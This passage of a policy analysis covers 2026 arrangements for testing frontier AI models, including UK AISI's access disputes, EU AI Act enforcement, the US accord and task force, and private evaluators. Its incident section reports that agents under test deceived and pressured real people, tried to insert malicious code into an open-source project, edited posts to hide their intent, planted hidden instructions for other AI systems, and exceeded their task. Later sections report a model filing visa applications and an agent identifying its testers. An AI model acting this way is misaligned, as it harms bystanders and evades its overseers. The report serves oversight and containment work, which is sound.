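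McBride's point about dependence still holds, because UK AISI lost access through a decision that Britain did not control and apparently regained it the same way. Lobbying failed to get an exemption in June but worked in October. It is too early to judge his two-year forecast, and one successful appeal is weak evidence about what will happen when a much more capable model appears.

The case for including UK AISI is that its testers find flaws that American testers miss. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute had more overall capacity than CAISI. The list of faults in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 includes British findings but no American ones. This supports him only weakly, because the list does not show whether American testers had enough time or access to find the same faults.

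The Amazon report showed that a third team could get around part of Fable 5's safeguards, even though American and British testers had both examined them before launch. Anthropic considered the weakness minor, but the episode supports the argument for having several groups test a model. It is not evidence that the British group is better than the others.

The reversal also does not show that UK AISI's technical work persuaded the White House. Reports credit Narayan's lobbying but do not describe the arguments he used. UK AISI had also found OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions during its tests in August, but no available account gives this as a reason for withholding models or restoring access.

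### Access for other governments

The June order applied to foreigners everywhere, so its wording covered staff from all nine of the Network's other members. Britain received most of the attention because it had the most access to lose.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks and about three months after the model's launch. Bloomberg reported that ENISA still did not have Mythos 5.1. The agency therefore had an older model than approved American organisations were using, but its access shows that the administration's restrictions did not permanently exclude every foreign public body.

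ENISA's wait is a poor test of whether European law can secure access, because the AI Act gives the powers to request information and evaluate general-purpose models to a different body, the EU's AI Office, which represents the Union in the Network. According to RUSI's analysis, developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

The June cut-off also gave other countries a reason to depend less on American companies. RUSI expected some to rely more on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It noted that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

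### What testers can do without early access

UK AISI can test a closed model (one that runs only on its developer's systems or those of approved providers) once the public version is available. With Fable 5.1, for instance, it could have examined the safeguards that ordinary users face and looked for ways around them. But those safeguards could have hidden much of the model's cyber ability. The institute would also be reporting faults in a product that people were already using, although the developer could still fix them.

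Test results can also help defenders after a model is released. After UK AISI published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, the National Cyber Security Centre warned organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. The model had already been out for two weeks, but organisations could still act on the warning.

Open-weight models give testers more freedom. Testers can run them on their own computers, modify or remove many of their safeguards, and repeat a test without the developer's permission. The developer cannot take back copies already downloaded. American officials also have less reason to demand the first look at these models. The review process they discussed in August was to cover only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

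These tests are most relevant to what attackers can do with freely available tools, but they can also give some idea of the frontier after a delay. If the lag of four to seven months that UK AISI found in its cyber tests holds, an institute limited to open models could not study one as capable as GPT-6 Astra until between January and April 2027. RUSI's analysis suggests that closed models keep a larger advantage in the most difficult kinds of exploitation, so the wait could be longer for the abilities that worry governments most.

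Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose other work for UK AISI that depends less on early access. The institute could help set requirements for private firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation body could certify the firms that meet them. The institute could also develop ways to verify agreements about AI and to trace what agents have done. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that it would need a wider mandate for the certification work and should avoid overstretching its technical staff. Those staff would also find it harder to keep their skills current if they rarely worked with the newest models.

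## August to October 2026: an accident in British testing and the security expected of evaluators

A developer that shares an unreleased model has to trust the testers to keep it under control. In late July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing tried to deceive and attack people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute disclosed this in early August. About a month later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access.

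### What the agents did

UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, and ran seven models on the two for a total of 122 attempts. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of those attempts. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files, some of them harmful, and tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems. One agent posted an offer to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found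 and reused what it had left behind.

UK AISI found no resulting harm, partly because people outside the institute were careful. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute admitted that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its unauthorised actions in one of its 35 attempts. Mythos 5 was therefore responsible for the other nine attempts that included unauthorised actions, out of its 43. The remaining five models made 44 attempts between them and took no unauthorised actions. These counts are a poor basis for ranking the models, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left, and a single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort.

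UK AISI could not tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. This uncertainty matters more for judging the model's intentions than for judging the safety of the test, because the messages reached real people either way.

OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported similar incidents, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. That suspicion is hard to apply to UK AISI, which sells no models and exposed its own mistakes in its report.

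### The conditions that allowed it

UK AISI had given the agents open internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. Both choices were common practice. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and conceded that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

Faults in the instructions contributed to the accident. In some attempts, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the task to solve the challenge. But agents also misbehaved in some attempts where they had everything they needed. UK AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

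The activity began on 25 July and went unnoticed until the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had built monitoring for the evaluation itself. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

Anthropic's own accidents had a different cause. Anthropic traced four incidents to cyber tests built by one outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A ban on open internet access would have prevented UK AISI's accident but not Anthropic's, because the testers in those incidents believed that the test was already offline.

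### The pause and the return to testing

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation, and the cyber ranges have the detailed network controls the institute already used elsewhere. Monitoring can flag or block actions outside the task as they happen. Designers also have to assume that a capable model may exceed its task. They must limit in advance what it could do and check that the intended solution works.

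The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped with the repairs. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had warned that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough" (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the three changes were in place and that it could resume "most evaluation activity". The pause had lasted about two months, so for part of the dispute over withheld American models, UK AISI could not have run its most dangerous cyber tests even with full access.

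UK AISI described this work as a first phase, and its use of "most" implies that some tests were still on hold. The institute had also promised to search its past evaluations for similar behaviour and to arrange an outside review by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In August it was still deciding what that review would cover. The institute published its own analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour on its blog on 23 October, but no findings from METR had appeared there by 26 October. Outsiders therefore had to rely on the institute's own account of whether the new controls worked.

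### What a developer needs before it hands over a model

Developers had reasons to be wary of outside access before July. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) records that in April unauthorised users reached the restricted model through a third-party contractor. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, ended up on a file-sharing network.

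*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) discusses the LLaMA case and rates the risks of different kinds of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote it for RUSI, with Google's support, after consulting 39 experts. The table shows the risks they rated "high" for four kinds of access.

| Access | What testers can do | Risks rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Remote queries | Send prompts and read the answers | Getting round safeguards |
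| Reading the model's internals | Inspect its weights and internal activity | Theft; accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | Retrain it or alter its safeguards | Tampering; getting round safeguards; harmful use; access that continues after the test |
| The computers that run it | Inspect or control the servers | Stolen credentials; access that continues after the test |

The ratings are expert judgements. The paper covers private evaluators and independent researchers, so it applies to government institutes only by analogy. It also rates the risk of model theft through remote queries as medium, because someone who collects enough answers can train a copy of the model.

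A cyber test like UK AISI's needs only remote queries, so the developer can keep the weights. But the testers need a version of the model with the filters off, which is the version a criminal would most like to use. A stolen password could be enough to gain access to it. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, and logs of every session.

Testers who need to work on the weights can go to the developer's premises or use a locked remote environment from which they cannot export anything. This keeps the model under the developer's control, but the testers lose some independence. The developer could watch them work, and they could not bring classified tasks into a building whose staff lack clearance. Remote queries raise the same problem to a lesser degree, since every prompt passes through the developer's servers.

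The developer also needs to know who will use the model and where. Hurel and colleagues call for security screening of staff, rules for storing transcripts, and an assessment of the evaluator's security before access begins. UK AISI also has its own secrets to protect. In an experiment it reported in April, an agent inside one of its test environments identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

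Liability is harder to settle. Hurel and colleagues suggest contract terms that protect evaluators who act in good faith, but such terms bind only the evaluator and the developer, so an outsider could still sue either of them over damage done by an agent. In the July incident, UK AISI chose to allow internet access and Anthropic's model took most of the actions, so a court could have had trouble dividing the blame. An agreement could at least state in advance who stops the test, who warns the people affected and who pays.

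Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to tell the developer about any dangerous capabilities they find within a fixed number of hours. The developer's home government will want to know whether a foreign institute may share details of unpatched software flaws with its own intelligence agencies or with other countries. The NCSC, which helped UK AISI secure its systems, is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. Close allies may accept that connection more easily than other governments.

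These protections would not have prevented the July accident. Hurel and colleagues recognise that a model may misbehave by itself, but they concentrate on human attackers and human error. Most of their controls protect the model from outsiders, rather than protecting people like those the agents contacted.

### How much of the internet to allow

Suppose an institute tests whether an agent can break into a simulated company network. With open internet access, the agent can download tools and read technical documentation, as a real attacker would. In a sealed environment, it has only what the testers provide. If it fails there, they may not know whether it lacked the skill or just a piece of software, so the test may understate its ability. Open access can overstate ability, because models may look up the answers, as CAISI had found.

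Open access also adds risk with every attempt. About 8 percent of UK AISI's attempts in July went wrong. If each new attempt independently carried the same risk, the chance of at least one unauthorised action in ten attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 10/122)¹⁰ ≈ 0.57, or 57 percent

At the rate for Mythos 5 alone, it would be about 90 percent. Both figures are rough, because the July attempts influenced one another and the faulty prompt may have raised the rate. Still, repeating attempts makes a score more reliable but also gives an agent more chances to do harm.

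Testers can compromise by giving agents access only to approved sites, through a monitored gateway. UK AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, and the trouble came mainly from what they sent out. A gateway that permits downloads but blocks messages, new accounts and uploads would keep much of the realism. A list of approved sites could not do this alone, because a site such as GitHub offers useful tools and also lets users contact the people who maintain them.

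Testers can also simulate the people involved. In September, UK AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Nobody outside the simulations was at risk, but a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in one.

Testers could sensibly start with the sealed version. If the agent breaks into the network there, they have their answer and don't need to take the extra risk. If it fails, they can read the logs, work out what it was missing and supply only that. This takes time, which is scarce before a release. When time runs out, the institute can publish the network restrictions with the score, so that others know the score may be too low.

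### Common rules and who could check them

On 16 October, soon after the summer's accidents, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices. CAISI, one of the contributors, had by then been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the government now preferred the term "super intelligence" to "AI".

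Several of the practices address what went wrong in London. Testers should state the limits of the task, restrict network access to a strict list where possible, limit communication between agents, and verify containment before they restart. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the guidance the most detailed federal advice so far on securing AI test environments and highlights its warning against relying only on other AI systems as monitors. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that developers came close to doing this because their tests produce too much data for people to read.

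Australia followed on 12 November with the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). It specifically covers cyber tests with safeguards reduced or disabled, and warns against relying solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards to manage risk. Under that advice, telling UK AISI's agents to leave people alone would not have been enough.

The two documents overlap enough that a common text looks achievable. The cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand set a precedent in May with a joint guide to AI agents. All of these countries except New Zealand belong to the Network. But according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), that guide is for organisations that build and operate agents, and evaluators have somewhat different needs.

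The Network has no common security standard for evaluators. Its July guide leaves out tests of agents, and Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for outside access to frontier models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, Britain's AISI hoped to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but did not seek to make them mandatory for developers.

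Someone would also have to check that evaluators followed any common rules. Developers can inspect an institute before they grant access, but a developer that disliked outside testing could make its requirements too strict. A national cyber agency has the expertise, although the NCSC would be judging controls that it had helped to introduce. METR is outside government, but Johnson reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic already rely too heavily on a few small research groups. Johnson also reports questions about why the two companies do not use established security firms.

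The members could instead inspect one another, as metrology institutes do. A visiting team could check that a supposedly sealed test is offline, try to get an agent past the network controls, and time how long staff take to stop it. Britain and Australia could go first, since their institutes agreed in May to collaborate on evaluation practice and both countries belong to the Five Eyes alliance. Extending the visits to all ten members would be harder, because visitors would learn where an institute's defences are weak.

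Strict rules on premises and vetting could also exclude members with small budgets. The Network could partly avoid this by matching each member's requirements to its level of access to models. An institute that tests only downloadable models has no secret weights to guard, but it still has to contain the AI agents it runs.

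## August to December 2026: how much legal force testing should have

The security practices that American and Australian agencies published in the autumn are voluntary, and so are the company agreements that give UK AISI and CAISI access to models. The European Union has gone further than any other Network member in making evaluation a legal duty. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand access to a frontier model and fine a developer that refuses.

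### What European law requires of developers

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which could cause large-scale harm. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this group unless its developer shows otherwise. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The American category of covered frontier models depends only on cyber capabilities.

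Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with up-to-date, standardised methods and document its attempts to make the model misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers must also notify the Commission once they know they are building one of the most advanced models.

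The details are in a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Signatories promise valid and reproducible evaluations. They should elicit the model's capabilities at least as skilfully as the people likely to misuse it. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the full assessment, or they search and find nobody suitable. They report the results to the AI Office around the time of release, but don't need its permission to go ahead.

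Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Meta had not signed by May 2026. Companies that refuse to sign still have to obey the Act, and the Commission has said it will trust them less than signatories and send them more information requests.

### The powers that began in August

Before 2 August, the Commission could talk to developers about these duties, but it could not investigate a breach, order a correction or impose a fine (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). The table lists what it can do now.

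| Article | Power | When the AI Office can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Whenever it needs to check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that may extend to source code | If the documents are not enough, or its panel of 60 scientific experts warns of a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk |

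Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion. Christoph gives the maximum for refusing access as 1 percent, but Article 101 applies the 3 percent limit to refusals too.

The AI Office plans to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers rather than fines. The European Commission says it would use its formal powers when those talks are not sufficient. A developer under investigation can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

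The office is also understaffed. It began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Christoph cites the research group Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that Europe mostly has the law it needs but lacks the means to apply it. It wants the AI Office to be able to test offensive cyber capabilities in-house instead of relying on developers' results.

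CEPS also points to a gap that more staff would not close. The AI Office can fine the developer of an open-weight model, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A foreign developer that sells a model in Europe must appoint a representative there, but the representative does not control those copies either.

### Whether the law has secured access

The best evidence comes from the timing of access to Anthropic's Mythos models. UK AISI published its tests of the first Mythos model in April, though it had no legal power to obtain it. The EU got a Mythos model about five months later, and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had begun testing Mythos 5 by mid-September.

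In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access to Mythos, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that once its powers began in August, the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos "if needed". Anthropic offered ENISA access at the start of June, possibly to settle the matter before the Commission could compel it. The Commission has not said whether the pressure made a difference.

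European caution may also explain some of the delay. The Star's *Anthropic offers EU access to AI model Mythos* (2026) reports that the two sides still had to settle how much access Anthropic would get to the EU's own systems through the model. The American restrictions on foreign access to Mythos 5 probably added to the wait.

OpenAI's conduct is evidence that the law had only a limited effect on access. The company gave the Commission access to a new model in May, before the enforcement powers began, and ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release in September. The same law applied to Anthropic that month, yet ENISA waited more than three months for Anthropic's model. The companies' own policies and their relations with Washington probably mattered more.

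ENISA does not have the power to demand a model, so its tests don't show the Commission using that power. The Next Web presents ENISA's access as an early example of Article 55 being applied, but that article sets out developers' duties rather than the power to demand a model.

The law may also not cover the models that UK AISI most wants to test. The AI Act applies to models that companies put on the European market. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission would have had trouble demanding access to it. A voluntary agreement can cover an unreleased model anywhere in the world, for as long as the developer and its government are willing.

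### An American accord and a new task force

As Europe began to enforce its law, the American government turned to promises from companies. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control, none of which involves a test by a government institute. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee all of this.

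Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. It created no new legal requirements, although the signatories accepted that laws or regulations might make sense eventually. Among its supporters, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

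On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Trump did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

The task force's first public action came five days later. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, 19 of them in August. Officials processed none of the applications, and the model had not hacked the department's systems. Police in Philadelphia also received a false tip about a murder from an Anthropic model.

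The leaders of the task force responded with a statement that all AI companies must "immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and repair any harm, a process they called "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, print the full statement and note that it left enforcement and penalties unclear. The officials cited no law but referred to a memorandum of understanding with the companies, presumably the September accord, which has no legal force.

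A company would still be unwise to ignore them. The administration had already used export controls against Anthropic that year, and the task force's vice chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon official. But a company that wants to comply has no definition of an incident and no deadline more precise than "immediately". Anthropic discovered its incidents in late September and told the task force on 9 October, and the statement is too vague to establish whether that was too slow. The EU's code gives developers two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the kind of harm.

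The task force may yet write clearer rules. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The task force has commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a system through which companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

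The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and would announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review their compliance.

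Because of the order of these dates, an auditor hired on 31 December may begin work a month before the company has standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If each company also writes its own minimum standards, six favourable audits could reflect six different levels of safety. The signatories could avoid this by keeping another promise in the accord, to meet regularly and agree on common standards.

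### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Two of the six companies had already let private evaluators in. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it would give six staff of METR, an American nonprofit, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

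OpenAI's arrangements involve more organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR's staff at Anthropic seem to have more freedom to follow an unexpected problem, while OpenAI gains a wider range of methods and depends less on one group's judgement.

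These evaluators may learn things that a government institute with remote access would miss. A tester who only sends prompts to a finished model cannot easily find out whether staff ignored a warning during training, or whether the company's own monitoring works. METR, which is present at both companies, could also spot when one has weaker controls than the other, if its agreements let it use what it learns at one to judge the other.

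Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners that American regulators place in large banks. METR has similar access but less authority, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR can publish a critical report, but it can't delay a release or make Anthropic renew its access.

Private evaluators therefore cannot replace government cooperation. They cannot run the National Security Agency's classified tests or warn a power company on a government's behalf, and a small nonprofit does not have the staff to test in every language the Network covers. But they could supply governments with evidence. Governments in London, Tokyo and Nairobi could all read a published METR report at the same time, without a separate agreement with each. The Network could agree on the minimum such reports should contain, including what the evaluators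 asked to see but did not get, and how much the company redacted. Redactions would most limit the value of evidence on flaws that an attacker could exploit, which is the evidence governments most need.

There is a risk of relying too heavily on one organisation. METR was also due to review UK AISI's handling of the July accident, which mostly involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. It would be judging UK AISI and Anthropic, whose accounts of the accident might differ, while depending on Anthropic for much of its access. More evaluators would help, and so would funding that came from neither side.

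### Talks with China and a British proposal

The American government opposes global AI bodies, but it is willing to discuss AI directly with China. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Treasury Secretary Bessent later said the two countries would share practices for testing models before release.

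Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account emphasised keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

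Neither country has promised to let the other test a model. CAISI already tests downloadable Chinese models, but Chinese testers have no similar way to examine closed American ones. Sharing test practices would help both countries modestly. The incident channel could be more valuable in an emergency, but the American side depends on companies reporting incidents to Washington, and the task force has yet to build the system for those reports.

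Britain is seeking agreement among a larger group. On 30 November, Prime Minister Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026).

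Washington might accept the Compact because Burnham is asking for shared principles, which do not require new oversight bodies like those the White House objected to in the G20. But Britain might take the promise of "independent checks" to mean tests by UK AISI before release, while the United States could point to the auditors that its six companies have agreed to hire.

A parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026). That order avoids a quarrel with Washington weeks after UK AISI regained access to American models. It also leaves the institute without legal power for as long as the negotiations last, and other G20 members can prolong them by not agreeing.

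### The encryption warning

In December 2026, the US government shared a warning with Britain about a danger that no public benchmark had been designed to measure. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) that they had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms or disclose their methods.

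The United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency before the companies made that statement. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that the agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid, that it concerned algorithms now in use, and that there was no immediate threat. At the meeting on 3 December, the American task force and the six companies repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

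The case shows how one government can check another's warning without having the model. Once someone explains a mathematical weakness, an expert can test it by following the argument or trying the attack on an example. Most findings about AI are harder to pass on. A claim that a model can plan a biological attack, for example, depends on the test, the prompts and the judgement of specialists, so British experts would need much more than a briefing to confirm it.

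This also supports voluntary cooperation, since the companies came forward and Washington told Britain within days of publicly advising a faster move to safer standards. But Britain has an unusually close intelligence relationship with the United States. Countries outside that relationship had to decide how urgently to replace their encryption without knowing which algorithms were weak. The companies did at least tell everyone what to move to, by saying that the newer American standards were unaffected.

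### Who has promised to test models

Few of these arrangements commit anyone to a test, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Commitment to test models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Developers must evaluate the most capable models; the AI Office may do so |
| White House accord | None | Companies monitor their own models; outside auditors check the controls |
| Task force's statement of 9 October | Unclear | None; it concerns incidents |
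| Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluator arrangements | Private agreements | Evaluators may examine models and company practices within agreed limits |
| US–China dialogue | None | None; the two sides may share testing practices |
| Manchester Compact | A proposal | None yet; "independent checks" are one of its aims |
| Encryption briefing | None announced | None |

Only the first gives a public body a right to test a model against the developer's wishes. The United States could get similar access through pressure, as it did when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, but it has no published rule that a developer or a foreign government could rely on.

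### The case that voluntary testing gives approval without power

Critics of voluntary testing worry that developers gain more from it than the public does. A developer can ignore an institute's advice and still mention the government's tests in its safety report, and customers may assume that the government was satisfied. UK AISI has always refused to declare a model safe, but many people who hear about its tests will not know this.

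Secrecy makes this criticism stronger. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said of the unpublished American framework that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". She added that outsiders could not see which companies and organisations had helped to shape it. A company that passes a secret test benefits from official approval, while its critics cannot argue that the test was too easy.

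The record supports part of this case. Developers released models in 2024 after both institutes had got past the models' safeguards, and when UK AISI lost access in September 2026, it could object only by lobbying. But the institutes have often got products changed without having power over them, as the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025 show. Both companies had good commercial reasons to make those repairs. It is much less clear what either would do if a finding meant abandoning a launch worth billions of dollars, which is when legal power would matter most.

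Legal power does not guarantee a better test. The European Commission can order a developer to hand over a model, but the developer could then offer little help with the tools and settings that bring out what the model can do. A developer that takes part voluntarily because it wants useful advice has a reason to help more. This may be partly why the AI Office prefers dialogue, since its staff are likely to learn more from a developer that is not preparing for a court case.

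### The case that binding duties drive partners away

One argument that defenders of the voluntary approach make is that it gives testers access now, while legislators are still debating. The British record is good evidence for this. UK AISI was testing unreleased models in 2024, two years before the EU's powers to demand access to one were due to take effect.

The other claim is that legal duties would drive developers or governments away. So far, the European evidence on developers is mostly against it. The Commission reports that most of the relevant companies signed its code, with Meta the main exception. These companies want European customers, and one set of rules for 27 countries is easier to follow than 27 sets. Defenders of the claim can reply that a developer may sell in Europe and still be more open with an institute that cannot fine it. Anthropic's long negotiation with ENISA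 fits that view, although the American restrictions could also explain much of its length.

The evidence on governments is more mixed. The EU and the United States have both remained in the Network since the AI Act became law, and their institutes have worked on the same guide to testing. However, The Next Web reports that Washington increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue, and that the Commission has agreed to cut back parts of the AI Act to help European competitiveness. The binding law did not end technical cooperation, but it gave the two governments another source of dispute. Having no such law offers little protection, since Britain imposed no duties on American developers and still lost its early access.

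The American record also suggests that a government can intervene in companies' affairs without a testing law. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, called the June export controls on Anthropic's models unprecedented, and the October statement on incidents cited no statute. A developer facing the European Commission can at least read the rule, know the maximum fine and appeal to a court.

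This may be why some developers want more law. OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework in June 2026, around the time Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft bill (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A large company also has a selfish reason to support rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, as Vice President Vance warned in Paris.

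A law confined to the most capable models would reduce that danger, and it could omit what sceptical governments object to most. It could require developers to notify the government of a new frontier model, give testers access for a fixed number of days and report serious incidents by a deadline, but let the company decide whether to release the model. That would be less demanding than licensing or what the EU already requires. The law would have the greatest effect in the United States, where most of the developers are. If it also allowed CAISI to share results with allied institutes, those institutes would no longer depend on each company's willingness to give them access. But only the United States could pass such a law, and it could just as easily forbid the sharing.
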